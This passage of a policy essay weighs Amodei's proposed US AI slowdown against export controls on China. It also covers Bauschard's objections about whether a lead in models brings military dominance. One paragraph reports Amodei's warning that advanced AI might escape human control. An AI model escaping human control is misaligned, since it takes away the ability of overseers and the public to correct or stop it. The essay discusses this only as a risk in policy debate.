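Parrack's argument gives good reason to think that the United States has time for a slowdown of several months. It gives weaker support for a slowdown of several years, because export controls would have to keep working while China builds more of its own chips. Amodei's plan also depends on export controls. His September essay asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports the Chinese commerce ministry's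 hostile response.

The controls may therefore make the last step of the plan harder. They protect the lead that gives American companies room to slow down, but also give China a reason to see the proposal as an attempt to contain it. China might still agree to a slowdown if it feared losing control of AI as much as Amodei does, or if the United States offered to relax the controls in return.

### What a lead in models is worth

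Amodei fears that if China led in AI, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains how a better model would lead to military domination. Drones also require minerals, factories, energy, engineers and supply chains. One country could have the best model while the other used AI in more of its factories and hospitals. Domination would depend on whether one side can do something the other can't counter, such as disabling its weapons through hacking.

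If Bauschard is right, losing a few months' lead in models would do less harm than Amodei fears, and the United States would have more room to slow down further. But factories and supply chains matter less if AI can do AI research by itself. A country that reached that point a few months earlier might use its faster research to extend its lead, until it could also design better weapons and hacking tools than its rival. Amodei expects this kind of acceleration, so his concern about the lead fits the rest of his argument.

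Bauschard finds a different inconsistency. Amodei warns that advanced AI might escape human control, yet assumes that the same systems would obey the Chinese state. If nobody can control such a system, neither country wins by building it first.

A large American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A slower American pace could make such a move less likely, provided China could see that the slowdown was real.
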